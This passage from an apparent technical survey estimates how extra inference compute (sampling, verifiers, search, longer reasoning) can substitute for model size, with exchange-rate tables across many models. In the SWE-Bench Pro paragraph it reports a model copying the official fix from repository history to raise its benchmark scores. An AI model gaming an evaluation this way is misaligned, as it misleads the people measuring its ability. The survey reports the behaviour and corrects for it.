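If s is three times g, for example, a 1% smaller model needs 3% more samples and 2% more compute, so σ is 0.5.

The formula also implies a minimum model size. Once E + A/N^α + B/D^β alone exceeds the target loss, no number of samples can reach it. Real pass@k has no such minimum, because any model with p above zero eventually produces a correct answer. The additive law must therefore overestimate the exchange rate when k is very large.

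A second version of the law avoids this problem. It assumes the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose mean and spread depend on N and D. Coverage then approaches 100% for a model of any size. Roberts and colleagues tested both versions by fitting them to 85 of the models and predicting the results of the 21 they had trained for unusually long. The additive version was off by 2.8% and the beta version by 8.4%. The test does not settle which version is better at large k, because even a 5-million-parameter model could draw only 200 samples on the test budget.

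The evidence for small models has limits. The largest model was tiny by current standards. The science scores are low partly because the method calculated pass@k from the probability that a model assigns to the exact text of the correct answer. Random guessing among ARC-Easy's four options would score 25%, far more than any of these models achieved before further training. Pass@k also assumes a perfect check, so it gives full credit for one correct answer among 27 even if nobody could tell which one was correct.

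### When the check makes mistakes

According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of picking the best of several samples assume an accurate verifier, which is rarely available. Software tests, for example, miss unusual inputs and sometimes reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected known correct solutions.

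Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones have very different effects on the exchange rate. Let τ be the probability that the check accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each sample then passes with probability q = τp + f(1 − p). If the user takes one of the answers that passed at random, the probability that it is correct follows from a formula by Iyengar:

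success = (τp / q) · (1 − (1 − q)^k)

If f is zero, the first factor is 1, and wrongly rejecting correct answers only raises the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, a check that rejects half of all correct answers doubles that number from 18 to 36. If f is above zero, the probability of success cannot exceed τp/q, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that an answer passes the check, but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

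The table applies the formula to the same two models, with p = 0.02 and p = 0.30. The check accepts every correct answer:

| Wrong answers accepted | Highest possible success, weaker model | Samples needed to reach 30% | Exchange rate for a tenfold cut (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 67% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 40% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 34% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 29% | unreachable | none |

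The exchange rate becomes infinite when the check accepts about 4.8% of wrong answers. The same check would still help the stronger model, whose accepted answers would be correct about 90% of the time. Iyengar also proved that false acceptances lower success by at most k · f on average. With f at 1% and five samples, they lower success by at most five percentage points, so exchange rates based on pass@k are still a fair guide when k is small.

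Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for programming. They accepted programs that passed the short test suites of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then used much longer suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. A weaker model cannot match a stronger one by sampling more if the stronger model's first answer is correct more often than the weaker model's accepted answers are. For this reason, several models could not match the accuracy of a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

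Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. A simpler explanation follows from the formula. If p is low, most samples are wrong, so even with a small f, many wrong programs pass for each correct one. Iyengar found that, on three programming benchmarks, the tests were more likely to accept a wrong program if it came from a stronger model. A weaker model's accepted programs can therefore be less reliable even though the tests are more likely to catch each of its mistakes.

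When tasks vary in difficulty, a program that passes the tests on a later try is less likely to be correct. In a simplified model by Stroebl and colleagues, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the language model solves 58% of the tasks on 87% of tries and the other 42% on only 13% of tries. The tests reject three quarters of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first try is correct 84% of the time. If the first try fails the tests and the second passes, that drops to 58%, because the task is probably a hard one. If the third try is the first to pass, it drops to 42%. Unlimited resampling raises overall accuracy from 56% to 72%, so it cannot match a language model that gets more than 72% right on its first try.

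The number of samples worth drawing also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted an undetected error as four times as bad as a correct program is good, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if compute was free. For some models, such as Code Llama, reliability fell more slowly, and many more samples were worthwhile when errors mattered less.

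These experiments covered short programming tasks with tests written by people, so the exact limits will differ elsewhere. A formal proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so the limit does not apply to it. Using several language models as judges may not help, because their mistakes overlap. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on the MATH problems but not on the science questions in GPQA.

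Iyengar also tested fixed rules for dividing compute among stronger models, more samples and more checking. Each rule did at least 2.5 percentage points worse than the best choice in some setting. Any report of an exchange rate for repeated sampling therefore has to specify how answers are checked, as well as the task and the target score.

### Majority voting

If there is no way to check answers, the simplest method is to take the most common final answer. With enough samples, this will be the answer the model is most likely to give, so the method solves a problem only if that answer is correct. If the model gives the correct answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, taking more samples makes the method less likely to choose the correct one.

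Majority voting therefore levels off early. Brown and colleagues compared it on MATH with two methods that use a reward model, a network trained to score answers. As the number of samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest accuracy gain for any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. With these methods, extra compute beyond about 100 samples could replace hardly any parameters.

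Better verifiers might be able to find those answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K, and over 90% contained valid reasoning. Most were valid even on problems the model rarely solved, so the correct answers were usually not lucky guesses.

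## Search and revision guided by a learned verifier

A reward model that scores only finished answers can only choose among those a language model has written. If it can also judge unfinished answers, a program can drop bad attempts early and use the compute on better ones. Small language models guided this way have scored higher than models 14 and 135 times larger, but the larger models answered each question only once, without a verifier. When both models use the same methods, the small model's advantage shrinks or disappears.

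### Process reward models

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, such as one line of working. Early versions learned from people who had marked individual steps as right or wrong. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a verifier on a published set of such marks and found it easy to fool. They suspect that this was because GPT-4 had written the marked solutions, while their own language model was Google's PaLM 2. They therefore used an automatic method:

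1. The language model writes a solution in steps.
2. From the end of each step, it writes several independent continuations, each leading to a final answer.
3. The share of continuations that reach the known correct answer becomes the label for that step. If 12 of 16 succeed, the label is 0.75.
4. The process reward model learns to predict this label from the problem and the steps so far.

The score estimates how likely this language model is to finish the problem correctly from that point. A mathematically sound step can still score low if the model usually goes wrong afterwards.

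Snell and colleagues use the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution. They then apply weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. For example, three solutions that end in 12 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 beat a single solution that ends in 15 and scores 0.9.

### Beam search

Beam search applies the scores while the model is still writing. With a budget of 16 answers, it can work like this:

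1. The language model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them.
3. The program keeps the best four and discards the rest.
4. The language model writes four possible next steps for each of the four it kept, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
5. The program repeats the scoring and selection until the solutions are complete, then takes a weighted vote.

The language model generates about as much text as it would for 16 independent answers. Lookahead search, a variant, generates up to k further steps before scoring each candidate, which multiplies the compute by k + 1.

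At small budgets, beam search did much better than independent sampling with the same verifier. At larger budgets its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst. Snell and colleagues think that a thorough search finds solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. More beam search lowered accuracy on easy questions but consistently helped on moderately hard ones.

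*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studied searches in which a language model acts as its own verifier by judging its partial solutions. Judging each one three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, because random errors in the judgements average out. Systematic errors remain however often the model repeats the judgement, so the gains level off.

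### Sequential revision

A model can also use extra compute to rewrite its own answers. Snell and colleagues found that existing models were bad at this, so they trained a version of PaLM 2 to do it. They drew 64 answers to each question and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers come before a correct one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes instead of starting again.

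The trained model writes an answer and revises it repeatedly, with only the four latest versions in view. A verifier or a majority vote then picks an answer from the whole chain. The last version is unreliable because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

Easy questions gained most from one long chain of revisions, while hard ones did better with several shorter chains in parallel, which can try different approaches. With the best mix for each level of difficulty, 64 answers did better than 256 independent ones. Choosing the best search method for each level gave a similar saving, with 16 answers nearly matching 64. However, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to every question to determine its difficulty, and they did not count this compute.

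### A model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues then tested whether search and revision could replace a larger model. They used 500 problems from MATH to compare PaLM 2-S*, a version of PaLM 2, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. The larger model gave one answer per problem using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

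Both models had the same total compute for training and use. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D_pretrain tokens and would write D_inference tokens over its lifetime if it answered every question once. This takes 6N·D_pretrain + 2N·D_inference FLOPs. A model with M times as many parameters needs M times as much for both parts. If the small model spends the whole difference on its answers, its inference-time compute can grow by a factor m, where

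6N·D_pretrain + m · 2N·D_inference = M · (6N·D_pretrain + 2N·D_inference)

Subtracting 6N·D_pretrain from both sides and dividing by 2N·D_inference gives

m = M + 3 (D_pretrain / D_inference)(M − 1)

The result depends on how much people use the model, which Snell and colleagues express as R = D_inference / D_pretrain. They chose three values of R. For M = 14, the formula gives:

| R | Compute factor m for the small model | Highest exchange rate at which it still wins (m/14) |
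|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 |

The term M in the formula comes from generating the answers, since the small model uses one-fourteenth as much compute per token. The other term divides the compute saved in training among all the tokens the model will ever generate. Each answer's share is large if that total is small, but it approaches zero as the total grows, leaving the small model with only about 14 answers for each one from the large model.

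This is why the same experiment favours the small model at low usage and the large one at high usage. If the exchange rate for some type of question were 5, the small model would win at R = 0.16 and lose at the other two values. The exchange rate excludes training compute, so R = 22 gives the closest comparison. Even there, the small model with revision stayed ahead on easy questions, which implies a rate below about 1.1.

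On the hardest fifth of the questions, the gain vanished because neither search nor revision made much progress at any budget. More pretraining was the better use of compute on these questions.

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) uses a similar break-even calculation for models of a single size. Given more inference-time compute, models whose training ended early matched fully trained ones while using up to 92% less training compute.

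### Tree search with both models

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, let a large model use the same methods as a small one. They compared the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a model specialised in maths. They also introduced a tree search called REBASE, which gives promising steps more continuations instead of keeping a fixed number of them. If the remaining budget is B continuations, a step with score r_j gets

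B · e^(r_j/0.1) / Σ e^(r_i/0.1)

rounded to a whole number, where the sum runs over all current steps. With a budget of eight and three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the best step gets six continuations, the next gets two and the last gets none. Monte Carlo tree search, the method from board games, did worse than plain sampling at every budget. It spent much of its compute on estimating the value of steps and left many solutions unfinished.

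The results below are for 500 MATH problems, and every method except greedy answering used weighted voting:

| Method | Model | Answers | FLOPs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7 billion | 1 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 30.0% |
| Greedy | 34 billion | 1 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 33.0% |
| Sampling | 7 billion | 32 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 43.5% |
| Sampling | 34 billion | 8 | 1.52 × 10¹⁴ | 41.0% |
| Sampling | 7 billion | 256 | 1.00 × 10¹⁵ | 45.5% |
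| Sampling | 34 billion | 64 | 1.21 × 10¹⁵ | 46.7% |
| REBASE | 7 billion | 32 | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| REBASE | 34 billion | 8 | 1.77 × 10¹⁴ | 42.9% |
| REBASE | 34 billion | 32 | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the small model needs about half the compute for similar accuracy. However, their FLOP counts are the same with and without the reward model, so the counts exclude its compute. The reward model has 34 billion parameters and uses almost five times as much compute to read a token as the 7-billion-parameter model uses to write one.

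The next table gives approximate exchange rates for this 4.9-fold cut in parameters. They assume that the large model's accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of compute between two measured points, and that the reward model reads each token once:

| Method and accuracy | Rate without the reward model | Rate with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 43.5% | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Sampling, 45.5% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
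| REBASE, 46.8% | 0.36 | 1.0 |

With sampling, the rate rises almost fourfold across two percentage points of accuracy, because the small model's accuracy is already levelling off. Including the reward model's compute triples every rate and removes the small model's advantage. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) doubles its estimate of the verifier's compute to allow for overhead, and doing the same here would raise the rates by another fifth. The rates are rough, because a difference of five problems in the large model's score can change a rate by a factor of 1.4.

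Wu and colleagues also determined the best model size for each inference budget, using Pythia models on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Their fit is

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

where C is the compute per question. The best size therefore grows as C^0.84. With ten times the compute, the best model is about seven times larger and writes only 1.4 times as many tokens. Small models are the best choice for small budgets, but most of any increase should go into a larger model.

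### Three billion parameters against 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared models that were much further apart in size. With search or sampling guided by a process reward model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 solved 75.6% of MATH-500, the same 500 problems. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 71.4% with a single chain of thought. On AIME24, a harder mathematics competition, the scores were 30.0% and 23.3%. Liu and colleagues give these FLOP counts for the Llama models and for a second pair:

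| Model | Pre-training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, with search | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ | 1.62 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.65 × 10²⁵ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ | 3.65 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion, with search | 7.56 × 10²³ | 8.15 × 10¹⁷ | 7.56 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 4.03 × 10¹⁸ | 5.96 × 10²⁵ |

By these figures, the exchange rate for a 135-fold cut in parameters is 0.72. But the inference count for the 3-billion model equals 256 answers of 400 tokens to each of 500 problems, which leaves nothing for the verifier. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the verifier reads each token once, the totals become:

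| Verifier | Inference FLOPs, 3-billion model with verifier | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| 7 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 |
| 72 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18 |

Together, the small model and the largest verifier have 75 billion parameters, so the 405-billion-parameter model is only 5.4 times larger than the two combined. Verifier size also affects accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one.

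The table also overstates DeepSeek-R1's inference compute, because it counts all 671 billion parameters of a mixture-of-experts model that has only 37 billion active. Counting active parameters reduces the total to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which means the 7-billion-parameter model uses 3.7 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 rather than one-fifth as much, even before counting the verifier. The smaller model was also trained on 800,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so part of its ability comes from the larger model's training.

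How much compute a verifier needs depends on how often it runs and whether it reasons before scoring. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which counts every call to the verifier, found that at medium and large budgets a 7-billion-parameter model did better when the verifier checked it every two to four steps instead of at every step. Some verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a score. In an example from *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), checking 8 answers this way takes about as much compute in total as generating 64 and scoring them directly. For verifiers of this kind, *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) recommends increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of checks per solution.

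Liu and colleagues also tuned the small Llama model's set-up. They tried three search and sampling methods with several verifiers and report the best strategy for each model, while the 405-billion-parameter model had one fixed set-up. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the small model led by two. A 1-billion-parameter Llama beat the 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 when it drew 512 answers, but with that many answers its AIME24 score dropped from five problems to three.

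Choosing a suitable verifier is an important part of this tuning, because search did worse than a simple majority vote with some of the verifiers. One problem asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A verifier that favoured short solutions gave a score of 0.81 to the answer 660, even though it contains the digit 6. With another verifier, the same language model wrote almost three times as many tokens and found the correct answer, 2,220. Searches with the same budget, stated as a number of answers, can therefore use very different amounts of compute.

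### Giving both models the same methods

A report that a small model beats a large one compares a single point on each model's curve of accuracy against compute. The small model's point is far along its curve, while the large model's is at the start, where it gives only one answer. This comparison shows that extra compute can make up for the difference in size at the large model's single-answer score, but not whether it can do so at higher scores, which the large model might reach with only a few more answers. Measuring an exchange rate requires both full curves, with methods suited to each model and all the compute counted.

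The best method can differ between the two models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared common methods under identical conditions and found that none was always best. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, small models did better with step-by-step search and large ones with independent sampling.

Liu and colleagues also tuned their strategy for Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, with these results on MATH-500:

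| Parameters | One chain of thought | Majority vote | Best strategy with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 14 billion | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

With a verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beats a single answer from the 72-billion-parameter model, which is 48 times larger. The extra compute narrows the gap between them, but the larger model still leads by 6.2 percentage points when it has a verifier too.

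The 7-billion-parameter model scores within 0.8 points of the largest one, but this is weak evidence that their abilities are equal. All models from 7 billion parameters upwards score between 90.6% and 91.8%, so the test barely separates them. The verifier may also account for much of these scores, since the strongest verifier had 72 billion parameters. Measuring the exchange rate between these models would require a harder test.

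More recent evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, applied the same nine methods to models of several sizes. The methods included majority voting and self-revision, but no learned verifier. The table compares two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters:

| Test | 4 billion, direct answer | 4 billion, best of nine methods | 32 billion, direct answer | 32 billion, one chain of thought |
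|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 40.9% | 63.0% | 44.4% | 66.5% |
| WeMath | 58.2% | 75.4% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| HallusionBench | 70.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 78.1% |
| MMStar | 61.7% | 71.1% | 72.7% | 74.9% |
| RealWorldQA | 71.8% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% |

On the first three tests, the small model's best method beats a direct answer from the large one, by almost 19 points on LogicVista. But with a single chain of thought, the large model outscores every method used with the small one on all five tests, so none of the nine methods gives a finite exchange rate at the large model's chain-of-thought score. The study limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so longer reasoning might have helped the small model more.

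Many comparisons still give search or a verifier to the smaller model but not to the larger one. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports that a small image generator with enough search can outperform a larger one without it. In *PROMISE*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same for a system that recommends short videos. For equal accuracy, adding a process reward model took fewer FLOPs than enlarging the main network, but the enlarged networks had no reward model. Accuracy also kept rising when they enlarged a network that did have one. Their reward model added unusually little overhead (15% more parameters and 10% more response time) because it reused the main network's internal results.

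Most language-model verifiers are much larger, typically 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and generalise poorly to unfamiliar subjects (*ReProbe*, 2025). Even a verifier built for the subject can do worse than a majority vote. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used one to choose among 64 answers to medical exam questions from each of three 8-billion-parameter models, and picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than the vote in five of six comparisons.

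## Longer chains of thought in reasoning models

Within a single long chain of thought, a reasoning model does much of what search and revision do. It tries an approach, checks the result without a separate verifier, and often goes back to try another. In 2026 comparisons within one family of models, a small model that reasons at length sometimes matches a large one that reasons briefly, probably with less total compute. On other tests, the small model falls short even at the highest reasoning setting tested.

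### How a model learns to reason at length

Ordinary language models can also write out intermediate steps, but they learn mainly by imitating text. Reasoning models go through a further stage of training in which they learn from their own successes and failures. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and programming tasks with tests:

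1. The model writes several solutions to a question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A separate reward covers the format.
3. The training algorithm makes the solutions with above-average rewards more probable, token by token, and the others less probable.

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest version each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

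The reward does not depend on the chain of thought. DeepSeek tried including the intermediate steps in the reward and found that this did not help. The model still learned to explain its steps, backtrack and correct its own mistakes, probably because solutions that do so reach a correct answer more often and training therefore makes these behaviors more common. Chains of thought then grow longer even though nothing rewards length directly.

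Users usually control the length through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways developers create these levels. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a keyword in their instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a token limit, and the software interrupts the reasoning when the model reaches it. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 models with different length penalties and text limits for each level, and that the highest level also adds an instruction to break the problem down fully and test edge cases.

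Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, learned its reasoning levels through training with a penalty for each token. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus λ for every token, the best strategy is to continue only while further reasoning raises the probability of success by at least λ per token. A lower λ therefore produces longer chains of thought.

Because the methods differ, the "high" setting means something different for each model. Zou (2026) found in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* that, even for one model at one setting, repeated runs of the same query could differ by a factor of 9.7 in reasoning tokens. Calculating an exchange rate therefore requires token counts averaged over many questions.

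### The compute-equivalent gain

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Find the point on the curve that has the reasoning model's score, and read off the training compute.
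3. Divide this by the training compute of the ordinary model from which the developer made the reasoning model.

OpenAI's o1 was probably a further-trained version of GPT-4o. At high effort, its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond corresponds to about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Its gains on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME mathematics competition were also equivalent to using about 10 times the pre-training compute. Estimates for the step from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

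Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked. One benchmark with little improvement involves identifying where a photo was taken. A gain of 1 is the right figure for such tasks.

The estimates are rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Training methods also improved over the years the curve covers, which makes the curve steeper and extra training compute look more useful than it is. The method may therefore underestimate the gain. The curve is also nearly flat at high scores, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute.

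### Separating the training from the thinking

A tenfold gain in a reasoning model comes partly from reasoning training, which improves the model once, and partly from longer thinking, which uses extra compute on every question. Only the gain from longer thinking is a trade between inference-time compute and model size, so a tenfold gain does not mean an exchange rate of ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking. Epoch AI attributed the model's gain without extended thinking to training, then divided the full gain by that amount to get the effect of thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

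Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. On these figures, a tenfold increase in tokens had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.4 to 3.2, or 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude. This is at or below the bottom of the range in Forethought's essay, which suggests 0.7 as a rule of thumb. It is also much less than in Hex, where 15 times as much search replaced 10 times as much training.

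Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 3.2 times less training compute has 1.8 times fewer parameters and 1.8 times less training data. Generating 10 to 20 times as many tokens with this smaller model then takes 5.6 to 11 times as many FLOPs. This exchange rate, for a 1.8-fold cut in both parameters and data, corresponds to an elasticity σ of 0.24 to 0.33. It is an average over the range from no extended thinking to a great deal of it, and it is at least as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate of the gain.

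Epoch AI's split also attributes some thinking to training. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Toby Ord, the author of the Forethought essay, corrected for this using the same data. Ord drew a trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the line at an equal number of tokens. That gap is the effect of training at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output:

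| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two splits also use different units. Ord's is in percentage points, and Epoch AI's is in factors of training compute. Ord's is more useful for estimating an exchange rate because it compares the models at equal output length. But the gain from longer output depends on the training, which taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. A model without that training would probably gain much less from writing that many tokens.

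### Models grouped by training compute

Another approach is to compare many released models directly, as Ruiloba Portilla did during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed limits on training compute, which would be less effective if developers could compensate by having models reason for longer.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands by training compute, each covering half an order of magnitude, and then into eight bands by the number of tokens they used. Averaging the scores of the ten best models in each combination gives a curve of score against tokens for each training band. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one band needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by a band with ten times its training compute.

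This ratio is within the range of 10 to 100 given in Epoch AI's earlier survey of ways to trade training compute for inference compute. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the ratio was about ten.

The token counts are totals for the whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model answered every question once, the totals average about 560 tokens per question in the higher band and 8,100 in the lower one. The first figure looks like the length of an ordinary model's worked answer, and the second like that of a reasoning model's chain of thought. If so, the models in the lower band benefited from reasoning training as well as longer thinking, and 14 is too low an estimate for longer thinking alone.

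The difference in training compute is also uncertain. Each band spans a factor of 3.2, so two models from bands that are nominally ten times apart can differ by a factor of 3.2 to 32. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute could therefore take between 6 and 200 times as many tokens, depending on where the models lie within their bands. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. The models come from different companies and years, and newer ones generally score higher with the same number of tokens.

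OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoid some of these problems because they came out on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same relative increase in tokens, so its lead grew as both reasoned longer. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that longer reasoning helps small models most on easier tests, but each gain was measured between only two effort levels.

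### A small model at high effort against a large one at low effort

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three models called Luna, Terra and Sol, in ascending order of price. Raschka interprets them as different model sizes and training budgets, but OpenAI does not publish the sizes. Sun and colleagues tested all three at several effort levels:

| Test | Luna, xhigh | Terra, xhigh | Sol, low | Sol, xhigh |
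|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 96.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.0% | 89.8% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8% | 74.2% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (software repairs) | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

On AIME, Luna at xhigh effort scores the same as Sol at low effort. On the other three tests, Luna scores slightly lower, but the gaps are within the margins of error, which are about 10 points either way for the last two tests.

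SWE-Bench Pro also shows that comparing effort levels can mislead. On the benchmark's original version, Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. But the files included the project's history, which could contain the official repair, and Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored the same at both levels, so the apparent gain from longer reasoning had come largely from looking up the repair.

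A larger set of runs allows a rough exchange rate. DeepSWE has 113 long software tasks, and its developers ran each model four times on every task at each effort level. From these runs, Sun and colleagues calculated what happens if a model gets a second attempt whenever its first one fails:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | low | low | 2.8% | $0.03 |
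| Luna | xhigh | xhigh | 70.6% | $0.43 |
| Sol | low | low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Sol | low | xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Sol | xhigh | xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Sol could match Luna's score of 70.6% by using low effort for both attempts on a random 36% of tasks and xhigh effort for the second attempt on the rest. This would cost $3.04 per task, about 7.1 times as much as Luna. According to the software company Vellum, Sol's price per token is 25 times Luna's, so Luna uses about 3.5 times as many tokens (25/7.1) to reach the same score.

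The exchange rate in FLOPs is 3.5 divided by the ratio of Sol's compute per token to Luna's, which is unknown. If compute were proportional to price, the rate would be 0.14, because Sol's price is 25 times Luna's. But prices are a poor guide to size. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price three weeks after its release, so Luna's launch price was one fifth of Sol's. If the compute ratio were 5, as the launch prices would suggest, the exchange rate would be 0.7. Luna needs more total compute than Sol only if Sol uses less than 3.5 times as much compute per token as Luna.

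This calculation treats all tokens alike, although most of the cost on DeepSWE comes from reading. An agent, a model that works through a task by running commands, rereads the growing record of its earlier steps at each new step. Much of this reading takes little new computation if software stores the results for earlier text. The rate also applies only at a score of 70.6%. Luna solved almost nothing at low effort, and even with two attempts at xhigh, it scored 9 points below Sol at the same setting.

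Other tests show a gap between the two models at high effort. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 80 points and Luna 75 on its index for coding agents, both at maximum effort. At launch, Luna's price per token was 80% lower than Sol's and its cost per task was about 80% lower, so the two models must have used similar numbers of tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, OpenAI reported 53.6 for Sol and 50.3 for Luna.

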